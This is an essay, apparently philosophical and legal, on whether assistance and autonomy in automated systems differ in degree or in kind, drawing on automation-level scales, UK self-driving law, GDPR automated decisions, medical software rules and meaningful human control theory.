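A bank could move through these steps one software update at a time, without any one update seeming drastic to its staff. At step 3 the program gives the loan officer a shortlist, at step 5 it prepares a loan that she approves with a click, and at step 7 it grants the loan and then notifies her.

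### The argument from continuity

The scale suggests an argument that no moral line separates assistance from autonomy.

1. The ten steps lead from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person.
2. Each step changes the person's part only slightly.
3. A slight change in the person's part cannot introduce a new moral feature.
4. Therefore no step introduces one, and systems at the top of the scale differ morally from systems at the bottom only in degree.

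Philosophers call this form of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that one could keep removing grains until a single grain is left and still have a heap. The reasoning is faulty, although people disagree about exactly why. It would also prove that midnight is part of the day, because no single second turns day into night. Slight changes can therefore add up to a change that none of them makes alone, so the third premise does not support the conclusion.

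This reply defeats the argument, but it doesn't show that autonomy crosses any threshold. A child also grows taller by tiny amounts, and no new moral feature appears at any height. When day turns to night, the sun is no longer above the horizon. Someone who thinks that autonomy is like nightfall has to say what is similarly missing once a system becomes autonomous.

A defender of the degree view can also drop the third premise and argue directly that both ends of the scale involve machine influence and human choice, in different amounts. At step 2 the computer already influences the outcome, since an officer is unlikely to choose an option that the program has left off the list. Human choices still affect the outcome at step 10, because somebody bought the program, set its limits and keeps it running.

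This version is stronger, but it depends on how broadly one describes human choice. "Somebody made a choice that led to this loan" is true at every level of the scale, while "Somebody decided to grant this loan" is true only at its lower levels. We can't determine from the scale which description matters morally.

### When silence changes its meaning

The most promising place for a threshold is between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. The officer may see the same proposal on the same screen and can stop it in both cases, but her silence counts as a refusal at step 5 and as permission at step 6. If she faints at her desk, the step 5 program grants no more loans until someone takes her place, while the step 6 program keeps granting them.

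How much this matters in practice depends on the workload. Suppose the program makes 1,000 proposals a day and the officer can properly read 100. If she approves only what she has read, at most 100 loans a day go out at step 5. At step 6, up to 900 can go out unread. With 50 proposals a day, she could read them all under either arrangement, and the bank's customers might never notice which one it used.

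The time allowed for a veto matters too. Sheridan and Verplank originally described step 6 as a computer that informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, whereas the later wording allows only a restricted time. A system that gives the person a week to object and one that gives two seconds both count as step 6, but the second is hardly different from step 7, where the person learns of the action only afterwards.

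In one respect the move to step 6 is a difference of kind, because it is the first step at which the system can act without a person's approval. Whether this matters morally depends partly on how one views omissions. An officer who reads a proposal, agrees with it and lets the time run out has arguably decided as much as one who clicks to approve it. If so, what matters is whether she considered the proposal, and she might fail to do that at step 5 too. But silence is weaker evidence of agreement than a click, since she may have been distracted or away.

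Countries face a similar choice over organ donation. Some take organs only from people who registered as donors, while others presume consent unless a person objected. The forms are about equally short, but few people would call the difference slight. People disagree about which arrangement is right because both have merits. Both also have merits for machines, since an emergency brake, for example, would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval.

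The reversal is therefore a good candidate for a moral threshold, but it does not fall between assistance and autonomy. Adaptive cruise control slows the car without needing approval, unless the driver overrides it. That puts it past step 5, although SAE's levels and ordinary usage both class it as assistance. A moral line drawn at the reversal would put cruise control on the same side as a driverless taxi.

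### Four stages in place of one scale

The ten steps also measure different things. Steps 2 to 4 reduce the number of options the person sees, steps 5 and 6 concern permission, and steps 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. If a bank told its officer about every loan but gave her no veto, she would have more information and less power than an officer who has a veto but is often away. It isn't obvious that either officer has a smaller part in the bank's decisions.

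Parasuraman and colleagues noticed a related limitation. The ten-step scale is mostly about choosing and acting, but machines also collect and interpret information. They therefore divided a task into four stages and rated the automation of each one separately, from low to high:

- acquiring information, as when sensors record a patient's heartbeat;
- analysing it, as when software detects that the rhythm is dangerous;
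- choosing what to do, as when the software selects a drug and a dose;
- acting, as when a pump delivers the drug.

A hospital could automate the first two stages completely and leave the other two to a doctor. Or it could let the doctor choose the dose and have the pump deliver it. Both systems are partly automated, but a single number for the level of automation would not show that they automate different stages.

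Porter divides autonomy differently, into three kinds of independence: from human intervention, from continuous oversight, and from explicit instruction. A factory robot that repeats a fixed routine alone in a locked room has a good deal of the first two and almost none of the third. A learning program that sends every output to an officer has much of the third but little of the first two. Porter adds that the first two can be separated only in theory, because a person who hasn't been paying attention can't intervene effectively.

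Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes autonomy in terms of five functions: perceiving, building a model of the surroundings, managing goals, planning, and adapting. A system becomes more autonomous as machines take over more of the work that people do in each function. But an autonomous system must perform at least one of the five, and a thermostat performs none, because it switches the heating on and off at fixed temperatures and its readings need no interpretation. So an account on which autonomy comes in degrees can still allow a difference of kind between some autonomy and none. That difference would separate thermostats from chess-playing robots, but many assistance systems would be grouped with the robots.

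### Two systems that cannot be ranked

A loan tool might collect an applicant's records, do all the analysis and recommend a decision, but be unable to grant or refuse the loan. Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and does little more than compare it with the gap the driver has set, but it works the throttle and brakes continuously. Porter counts credit scoring and lane-keeping, a close relative of cruise control, as two forms of partial autonomy. Credit scoring performs some elements of a whole task, while lane-keeping performs the whole of a smaller part.

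Suppose we rate each stage from 0, where a person does everything, to 10, where the machine does. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Stage | Loan tool | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 8 | 5 |
| Analysing it | 10 | 2 |
| Choosing | 5 | 6 |
| Acting | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

If all the stages count equally, the two systems have the same total. If analysis counts double, the loan tool scores higher, 33 to 25. If acting counts double, the cruise control scores higher, 33 to 23. The loan tool rates as more automated when 3*a* + 8*n* is greater than *c* + 10*x*, where *a*, *n*, *c* and *x* are the weights for acquiring, analysing, choosing and acting. Different ratings would change these numbers, but as long as each system scores higher than the other on at least one stage, either can rank first, depending on the weights.

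Without weights for the stages, we can say that one system is more automated than another only if it scores at least as high on every stage and higher on at least one. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Sifakis also claims only a partial order for his five functions, and he limits it to systems with identical goals. It therefore can't rank cruise control against loan software, because their goals differ.

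Many of the comparisons that people care about don't require weighing different aspects of autonomy against each other. For example, if two programs rank loans using the same data and analysis, but one also grants them, that one is more autonomous because it does everything the other does and more. The idea of degrees therefore works well when an engineer turns an assistant into an autonomous version of itself. It works badly for assistance systems and autonomous systems in general, because it assumes that every assistance system has less of something than every autonomous system.

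The weights can't come from engineering alone. Someone worried about privacy will give most weight to acquiring information. Someone who cares whose judgement decides an applicant's future will emphasise analysis, since an officer who receives a finished assessment may have little left to decide. Someone worried about injuries will emphasise acting, because a person can ignore a bad recommendation but can't undo the damage once a car has accelerated into the vehicle ahead. These people may agree on every fact about the two machines and still disagree about the weights because their values differ. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, makes a similar point about combined scores for machine intelligence, where choosing the tasks and weights is a design decision and there is no consensus on how to make it.

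Weighting each stage by the harm its errors cause would only partly avoid this. It would fit Müller's emphasis on risk, and some of the inputs can be measured, such as how often a system makes a mistake. But the loan tool causes wrongly refused mortgages and the cruise control causes broken bones. To add these together, someone has to decide how many refused mortgages are as bad as a broken leg. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as "an objective basis" for choosing what to automate and how far. It may provide one for assessing how each design affects an operator's workload or attention, but an overall ranking also depends on a judgment about how to weigh different harms.

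None of this refutes the view that the difference is one of degree. Health also comes in degrees, although nobody can say without a value judgement whether a person with bad knees is healthier than one with poor hearing. But the need for such judgements means that the view can't rest on technical facts alone. It also brings the two sides closer than they first appear. Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree could give so much weight to acting without approval that no amount of automated analysis could make up for it. In practice, they would treat unapproved action much as someone who believes the difference is one of kind would.

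### Whether levels are the wrong idea

Some critics object to the levels themselves, however many scales are used. Levels suggest that a fixed amount of work is divided between the person and the machine, so that as one does more the other does less. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) reject this picture in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They argue that autonomy has at least two dimensions, the ability to look after oneself and freedom from outside direction, and that a machine can have much of one and little of the other. They also argue that machines don't simply replace people, because automating part of a task changes the rest of it, and the people who remain have to coordinate with the machine.

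In the bank example, once the program grants ordinary loans by itself, the officer's job changes rather than shrinks, and may become harder. She now handles complaints, deals with strange cases that the program passes to her, and tries to notice when its decisions have started to drift.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It recommended that the department stop relying on levels of autonomy, because they focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. It also held that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) makes a similar criticism of the SAE levels used for cars. These levels describe how a driver and a car divide the work, but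 a driverless car also depends on road markings, maps, maintenance crews and the behaviour of other road users. The same car may need much more help in an old city centre than in a quiet suburb with wide roads.

These criticisms both support and weaken the case for a difference of degree. If every machine depends on people, then no system operates with no human involvement at all, which would be the clearest difference of kind. But if human involvement changes form rather than simply shrinking, there is no single quantity that autonomous systems have less of.

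The critics are right about dependence, though it may matter less to the person affected by the decision. A bank that uses a program to refuse a woman's loan application still depends on dozens of employees to maintain the software, check its statistics and answer the telephone. Yet nobody considered her application, and she may reasonably care more about that. So mutual dependence counts against a single scale of human involvement, but it doesn't remove the possible threshold at approval.

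Levels of automation also have a good defence. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an article in the journal Ergonomics, researchers had traditionally treated automation as a choice between having a person do a task and having a machine do it. Intermediate levels gave designers more options, and researchers discussed them as a way to keep operators involved, so that operators would understand the situation better and have fewer of the problems of being out of the loop. On this account, levels were partly a remedy for the neglect of people that critics later blamed on them.

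Parasuraman and colleagues also anticipated some of the criticism when they presented their model in 2000. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can create new demands for coordination, and they saw this as a reason to choose the type and level of automation carefully. Their model and the criticism are compatible if levels describe only how a particular job is divided at a particular moment, not everything else the job depends on.

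Levels are helpful when used in this way. Engineers need a way to describe the choice between a program that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody objects, and so do regulators who want to forbid one of those options. That may be why people keep inventing new scales, most recently for software agents. But when a bank moves its program from step 5 to step 6, it changes what happens if its officer says nothing. A customer may care far more about that change than about a move from step 3 to step 4, though each is a single step.

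## The case that the line is made by assigning duties

On the view that people draw the line between assistance and autonomy by assigning duties, the line is a rule about who must pay attention, and so about who has failed if nobody does. The rule can be sharp even if the machines on either side of it differ only slightly. The age limit for buying alcohol is a similar rule. People mature gradually, but a British shop may sell alcohol to a woman on her eighteenth birthday and not on the day before. Her birthday changes the shopkeeper's duty, and Parliament chose a birthday because shopkeepers can't assess the maturity of every customer.

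Unlike the threshold at approval, such a rule also separates adaptive cruise control from a driverless taxi, because a driver using cruise control has to watch the road and a passenger in the taxi does not.

### A bright line on a smooth scale

The main defence of a rule about attention comes from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the two public bodies that recommend legal reforms in Britain. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), their joint report, accepts that automation is a technical continuum, on which a very good assistance feature may look much like one that drives the car. But it calls the legal difference "profound" and recommends a clear line between features that need a person's attention and features that don't.

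Proponents give three reasons for drawing the line this way. People find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it, so the law should not rely on someone to notice hazards after allowing her to look away. Drivers also need to know which kind of feature they are using, because someone who thinks that an assistance feature is self-driving may stop watching. Finally, manufacturers need a target, because they would have less reason to build a car that is safe without supervision if the law treated it no better than one that needs supervision.

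The Law Commissions also argue that the line has to be sharp "because humans either pay attention or they do not". This is doubtful as psychology, since a driver who is talking on the phone pays some attention to the road. But the case for a sharp line doesn't depend on it. To decide whether a driver was at fault for missing a red light, a court has to know whether she had a duty to look. A law could impose an intermediate duty, such as glancing up every ten seconds, but drivers would struggle to follow it and prosecutors would struggle to prove a breach.

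Suppose a car drives itself through a red light and injures a cyclist. If the driving feature is assistance, the police may prosecute the driver. If it is self-driving, the Law Commissions would give the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drove. A regulator would take the matter up with the company that put the car forward for approval, mainly to stop it happening again, and the insurer would compensate the cyclist without anyone having to prove fault.

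### Watching the road and answering an alarm

The Law Commissions recommend a test under which a feature is self-driving if it can drive safely and legally even when no individual is monitoring the surroundings, the vehicle or the way it drives. The difficulty is mostly in deciding what counts as "monitoring". A person can hear a telephone ring without having watched it, and somebody in the driving seat could likewise respond to an alarm while reading a magazine. The test therefore allows a car to issue a transition demand, a signal to the person to take over within a set time.

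The Law Commissions attach three conditions to these demands. The signal must reach several senses, for instance through a vibrating seat as well as a sound, so that a deaf person who isn't looking at the dashboard will notice it. It must give the person enough time to understand what is happening on the road. And the car must reduce the danger if nobody responds.

They could not say how much time is enough. International rules for automated lane keeping set a minimum of ten seconds, but research had not established a figure, and the right one probably depends on the road and on what the person was doing. They left the company to justify its choice. They also rejected a proposal that the car must always be able to leave the traffic lane when nobody responds, because human drivers can't always do that on a motorway without a hard shoulder. At a minimum, they expected the car to stop in its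 lane with its hazard lights flashing.

Other countries require more of the person in the seat. Under German law, she must take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer cope, and under French law she must make way for emergency vehicles. At SAE's Level 3, she is expected to notice an evident failure such as a burst tyre. The Law Commissions objected to all of these. Even attentive drivers often mishandle a burst tyre, and such incidents killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. Someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. The Commissions also suspected that lists of exceptions would reflect what the car couldn't do rather than what a distracted person could, and that companies would use these lists to blame the person for the car's failures.

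A Slovak law in force since 1 December 2026 lets the person at the wheel do other things while the car drives, but according to Refresher's *Taxík bez šoféra už čoskoro aj na slovenských cestách*, she has to take over in a critical situation even if the car doesn't ask. The same car could leave its occupant with different duties in Bratislava and Birmingham. This is good evidence that people make the line, but it doesn't follow that every line is equally good, just as a drinking age of six would be unreasonable even though countries can reasonably choose different ages.

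The Law Commissions first proposed that a car could count as self-driving while somebody watched it over a video link. During the consultation, critics replied that it made no sense to treat a person's watching as essential inside the car but irrelevant outside it. The Law Commissions agreed and applied the same test to both. A remote assistant may answer a request for help, such as whether the car can mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, but a car that needs somebody to watch for danger does not count as self-driving.

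### The user-in-charge

The Law Commissions call the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car a "user-in-charge", a role between driver and passenger. She must be fit and qualified to drive, and she remains responsible for insurance, loading and children's seat belts. The Law Commissions would initially forbid her to sleep or use a handheld phone, but she could watch a film on a built-in screen if it switched off when the car issued a transition demand.

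Crossing the bright line therefore relieves the person in charge of the duty to watch and control the driving, but leaves their other duties in place. This makes the line easier to defend, since it doesn't require a claim that the human no longer has a role. Cars with nobody in charge on board form a further category, in which a licensed operator oversees the journey and anyone inside is a passenger.

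The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adopts most of this scheme for Great Britain. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". It satisfies the self-driving test if its makers designed it to travel this way in particular places and conditions, and it can do so there safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence.

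Part of the line is a political choice about risk, because an engineer can measure how often a car crashes, but somebody has to decide how many crashes are acceptable. Some people who responded to the Law Commissions thought driverless cars should be allowed once they were 5 or 10 per cent safer than human drivers, while others wanted a much larger margin. The Act requires the minister to set principles that aim at the safety of "careful and competent" drivers or better. This is stricter than requiring the safety of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

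The Act also covers handovers from the car to the user-in-charge. If she ignores a transition demand, her immunity ends when the time runs out, even if she has not taken control. But she keeps it for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. If she does take over, the car's earlier driving may have left her approaching a queue of traffic too fast. She commits no driving offence if she then drives as a careful person would and still hits the last vehicle.

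### Whether a legal duty can make a moral difference

The Act is an unusually clear example of people drawing the line. A minister may authorise a whole type of vehicle or only particular vehicles, and an authorisation takes effect when it is entered in a public register. Suppose two people let identical cars drive along the same motorway and look away from the road for five minutes, but only one of the cars is in the register. The person in the registered car is a user-in-charge doing what the law allows, while the other is a driver neglecting her duty.

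Legal rules that assign duties often change what people morally owe each other, so the difference they make need not be only legal. Driving on the right is not wrong in itself, but it is seriously wrong in Britain because other people rely on the rule against it. A cyclist similarly relies on someone having taken care that the car behind won't hit her. If the rule gives that job to the driver, a driver who looks away fails her. But when the job belongs to a company that has shown that the car is safe without supervision, the person in the seat can read without failing anyone.

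This defence works only if the duty goes to somebody who can carry it out. Parliament could make passengers in driverless taxis responsible for watching the road, but it would be unfair to blame a passenger in the back seat for a crash she couldn't have prevented. The Law Commissions rely on the same principle when they object to making a distracted person listen for sirens. The view that the line is made by assigning duties is therefore most plausible with this condition, but the line then depends partly on facts about human attention that no legislature can change.

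Under the Act, a minister can suspend an authorisation, which would turn the user-in-charge back into a driver without any change to the car. But the user-in-charge keeps her immunity if she could not reasonably have known about the suspension.

The Act's provisions on the self-driving test and the user-in-charge were still not in force in June 2026. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft of ten principles closed on 9 September. These include predictable behaviour and safe conduct around emergency services. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government saw no need for a separate principle about driving without human monitoring, which is already part of the Act's test. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK supports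 the "careful and competent" standard on behalf of technology companies and expects another consultation, on the wider rules, around the turn of the year.

Driverless taxis have a separate permit scheme. Ministers laid regulations for it before Parliament in April 2026, and Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026) reported that the first journeys were expected later that year. Applications for wider deployment, which Mondaq (2026) expects from 2027, depend on the rules that are still missing.

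### When the better machine leaves more to do

A driver's duty to watch the road doesn't shrink as the car becomes more capable. A Level 2 system that can steer, accelerate and brake on nearly any road can handle roundabouts, parked vans and side streets, yet its driver has to watch constantly. A Level 3 system may work only in slow motorway traffic, but the person in the driver's seat may answer her email until the traffic speeds up.

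A machine can relieve someone of the duty to watch if it is reliable unsupervised and recognises its own limits, even if it can do very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the versatile system handles a thousand kinds of situation but makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 kilometres, without warning. The limited system handles only traffic jams, but it makes such mistakes far more rarely and recognises when the jam is ending, so it is the only one of the two that allows a person to stop watching.

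The comparison is a problem for ranking systems by how much they do, because that ranking would put the versatile system closer to a driverless taxi. The comparison fits the view that assigning duties makes the line, but it also leads to the most serious objection to that view, which is that a company could hand nearly all the driving to the machine and leave the blame with the driver.

In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, Mütze (2024) makes this complaint about UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". When he wrote, regulators were considering whether to let these systems start manoeuvres themselves. A car might then pull out to overtake without the driver having asked or agreed, and the driver would still be responsible if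 it hit somebody.

Mütze argues that, to an ordinary citizen, such a system hardly differs from a Level 3 system that changes lanes on a motorway. Both control the car, scan the road and react to other traffic. The main difference is the role the rules impose on the driver. He thinks this role is unfair, because drivers have no training as supervisors and people are poor at watching a machine for long periods. Regulators also accept weaker performance from assistance systems on the grounds that the driver has a duty to correct them.

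He wanted regulators to prohibit hands-off driving and these manoeuvres at Level 2 until scientists agreed they were safe. He made an exception for emergency functions, such as one that steers the car to a safe stop when the driver falls ill.

It can be fair to hold people responsible for a manoeuvre they did not start. A driving instructor may be at fault if she lets a pupil pull out in front of a lorry. But an instructor has trained for the job, agreed to do it, and expects a beginner to make mistakes. The owner of an assistance system may have used it for months without an error, and probably bought it to make driving less work. The comparison suggests that holding drivers responsible could be fair if they had better training and systems that gave them time to object, though it is doubtful that many drivers now have both.

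Regulators went ahead and allowed manoeuvres of this kind on motorways. In January 2026, DonanımHaber's *Tesla FSD için Avrupa'da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor* reported that a UN task force had finished a revision of the rules that would extend them to city streets and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver would still have a duty to watch in all of these cases. The revision was due to take effect in January 2027 if it passed the remaining votes.

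The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has given the fullest practical reply to the critics. In April 2026, after 18 months of testing, it became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's most capable system for ordinary drivers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, the RDW has stressed that this is an assistance system and that the driver remains legally responsible. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. In June the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents".

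That record is reassuring about common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. Western Europe has a few road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so one would expect no deaths over 24 million kilometres even without assistance. The record also doesn't resolve Mütze's complaint about fairness, since a system could be safe on average and the wrong person could still be blamed when it fails.

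Later changes put more emphasis on supervision. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes an update that warns drivers earlier and requires them to hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour. Ten other countries had recognised the Dutch approval by then. France still refused to authorise the system as it stood, while Germany supported approval across the European Union after Tesla agreed to let drivers set the car to exceed speed limits by at most 10 per cent, down from 50. National experts were due to discuss EU approval on 15 December and might vote on it then. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

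### Who may call a car self-driving

A line drawn by assigning duties is of little use to people who don't know which duties are theirs. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that the German transport minister called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, because the system doesn't take over the whole task of driving. Tesla now sells it in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", which makes clear that the driver must supervise the system, as was already the case under the old name.

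Britain has gone further and restricted the words used in marketing. The 2024 Act made it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use certain words to promote a vehicle that has not been authorised, but ministers did not specify the words until 2026. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) lists eight: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026).

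Under the rules, a dealer may not call the whole car autonomous but may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", since nobody will take that to mean the car can do without a driver. A separate offence applies to marketing with other wording that is likely to confuse people, and the Department for Transport expects it to cover misleading uses of "robotaxi" and "AI driver".

Until ministers can authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act, advertisers may use the restricted words for a car only if it is on an older list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. An advertiser who calls an unlisted car "self-driving" therefore commits an offence even if the car can drive itself. This rule makes more sense if the term is used to tell people whether they have to watch than if it only describes what a machine can do.

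### When a score is already a decision

When software makes decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the duty that matters is to consider the applicant rather than to watch for collisions. European law draws a line here too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her case and contest the outcome.

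The word "solely" seems to put the line between decision support and autonomy. Article 22 applies if the program refuses a loan, but not if an officer refuses it after reading the program's advice. A bank could then try to avoid the article by having an officer click to confirm every refusal. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

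In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case, C-634/21, concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, and it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since it only calculated a probability that she would repay and left the loan decision to the lender.

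The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's choice counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender to explain a score it had not calculated and might not understand, and the agency that could explain the score would have no duty to do so.

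Under the judgment, a system crosses the line because of how other people use it. Under the rules for driving, by contrast, a driver's neglect does not turn cruise control into a self-driving feature. If loans were treated the same way, an officer who approved every score unread would be doing her job badly, but the score would still be advice. The Court's approach is better for applicants, because a duty that the officer routinely neglects does not help them. But it loses some of the sharpness that made rules attractive, because "draws strongly" is a matter of degree and an agency may not know how much weight each of its customers gives to a score.

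Legislators have since changed the line's legal consequences. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Under these, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone. The Act keeps strict limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. It lets organisations automate most other significant decisions, provided people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

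The British Act also allows a minister to specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Drawing the line by regulation can settle whether a bank owes its customer a review, but not whether an officer actually thought about her application.

The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025. Companies can already automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, and the proposal would let them use that exception even when a human could have made the same decision. A lender could then automate more of its refusals, although the line itself would not move.

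### Two lines in medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, such as treatment guidelines. It must support or advise the professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

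A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind its choice could meet all four criteria, but one that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray could not, even if a radiologist examines every image and makes the diagnosis herself. The rule therefore separates advice that a professional can check for herself from software that the regulator wants to check. This is different from separating assistance from autonomy, since many assistance systems count as devices. The FDA also reasons that a doctor who must act immediately may be unable to review a program's grounds, however clearly they are set out.

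In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on how it applies the statute. It had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible if a list would only have added bad options, but doctors may also find a single recommendation easier to accept without thinking.

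The American Medical Association draws a different line in the coding system that American doctors use to describe and bill for their work. The Association sorts software by what the machine contributes.

| Class | What the machine does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions | Interprets the data and reports |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result | Interprets the result and reports |
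| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions without a doctor's involvement at the time | Acts on the conclusions, or may contest them |

The autonomous class has three levels. At the lowest, the machine offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and nothing happens until a doctor acts. At the middle level, it starts the process but alerts the doctor, who has a chance to override it. At the highest, it starts treatment or further care, and a doctor who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it. The change from silence blocking an action to silence allowing it, which the ten-step scale placed between approval and veto, therefore falls within the autonomous class.

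A program at the lowest of these levels would be a decision-support system by the definition used here, because a doctor makes the final decision. The Association calls it autonomous because no doctor interprets the data. Neither classification is wrong. Someone who pays for medical work needs to know who interpreted the data, while a patient about to receive a drug may care more about who decided to give it. If assigning duties makes the line, each duty worth assigning can have its own line, and it makes little sense to ask which is the real one.

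Another difference is that the American device rule depends on how the maker intends professionals to use the software, whereas the European Court in SCHUFA looked at what lenders did with the score. Under the American rule, the antibiotic program can legally remain mere support even if doctors at a hospital accept every recommendation without opening the evidence behind it.

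## The case that control and ownership of the decision matter more

A doctor who accepts every suggestion from an antibiotic program without reading the evidence still makes the final decision, but she contributes almost nothing to the treatment. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that we should ask whether the outcome depends on human reasons and whether anyone can honestly call the decision their own, not whether the system assists or acts alone.

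### Tracking and tracing

The best-known account of such control came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They thought that putting a person in the loop was not enough, because that person might only press a button "in a reflex when a light goes on", as two earlier writers had put it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have too little information and time, and that the way a screen presents the options can sway them.

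Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to good reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured man in the street and know she ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because the process behind her behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she chose that method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to complicated machines and turn the theory's two requirements into conditions for meaningful human control.

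The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system responds in this sense depends on what it would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you turn on the television during the Wimbledon final and see Federer win, but the broadcaster is showing last year's match because of rain. Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief that he is champion is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you don't know it.

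Machines can be right in the same accidental way. One image classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, and it seemed to work perfectly because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough to show that a system tracks the right facts. Tracking them is also only half of the condition. The system's behaviour must change when the facts give people a reason to want something else. A weapon that correctly detected children near a target and attacked anyway would fail the condition if its commander's reasons required calling off the attack.

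The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink.

Tracing requires one person who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for what it does. Programmers may know a machine's weaknesses but assume that its users will answer for what it does, while the users accept that responsibility but think the machine is better than it is. Tracing then fails, even though the group as a whole has the necessary knowledge and willingness. An organisation can't fix this simply by naming someone as responsible if she hasn't been trained to understand the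 machine.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to airline pilots, whose planes have systems that steer away from other aircraft in an emergency. A pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do, and the designers ought to make such checks possible. She still has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics she has never met, and if one of them failed to do the job properly, that person may be responsible for a crash.

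Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who wants an unlawful attack might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons and she understands what it will do, and that control is why she is clearly to blame.

### A supervised car and an unsupervised one

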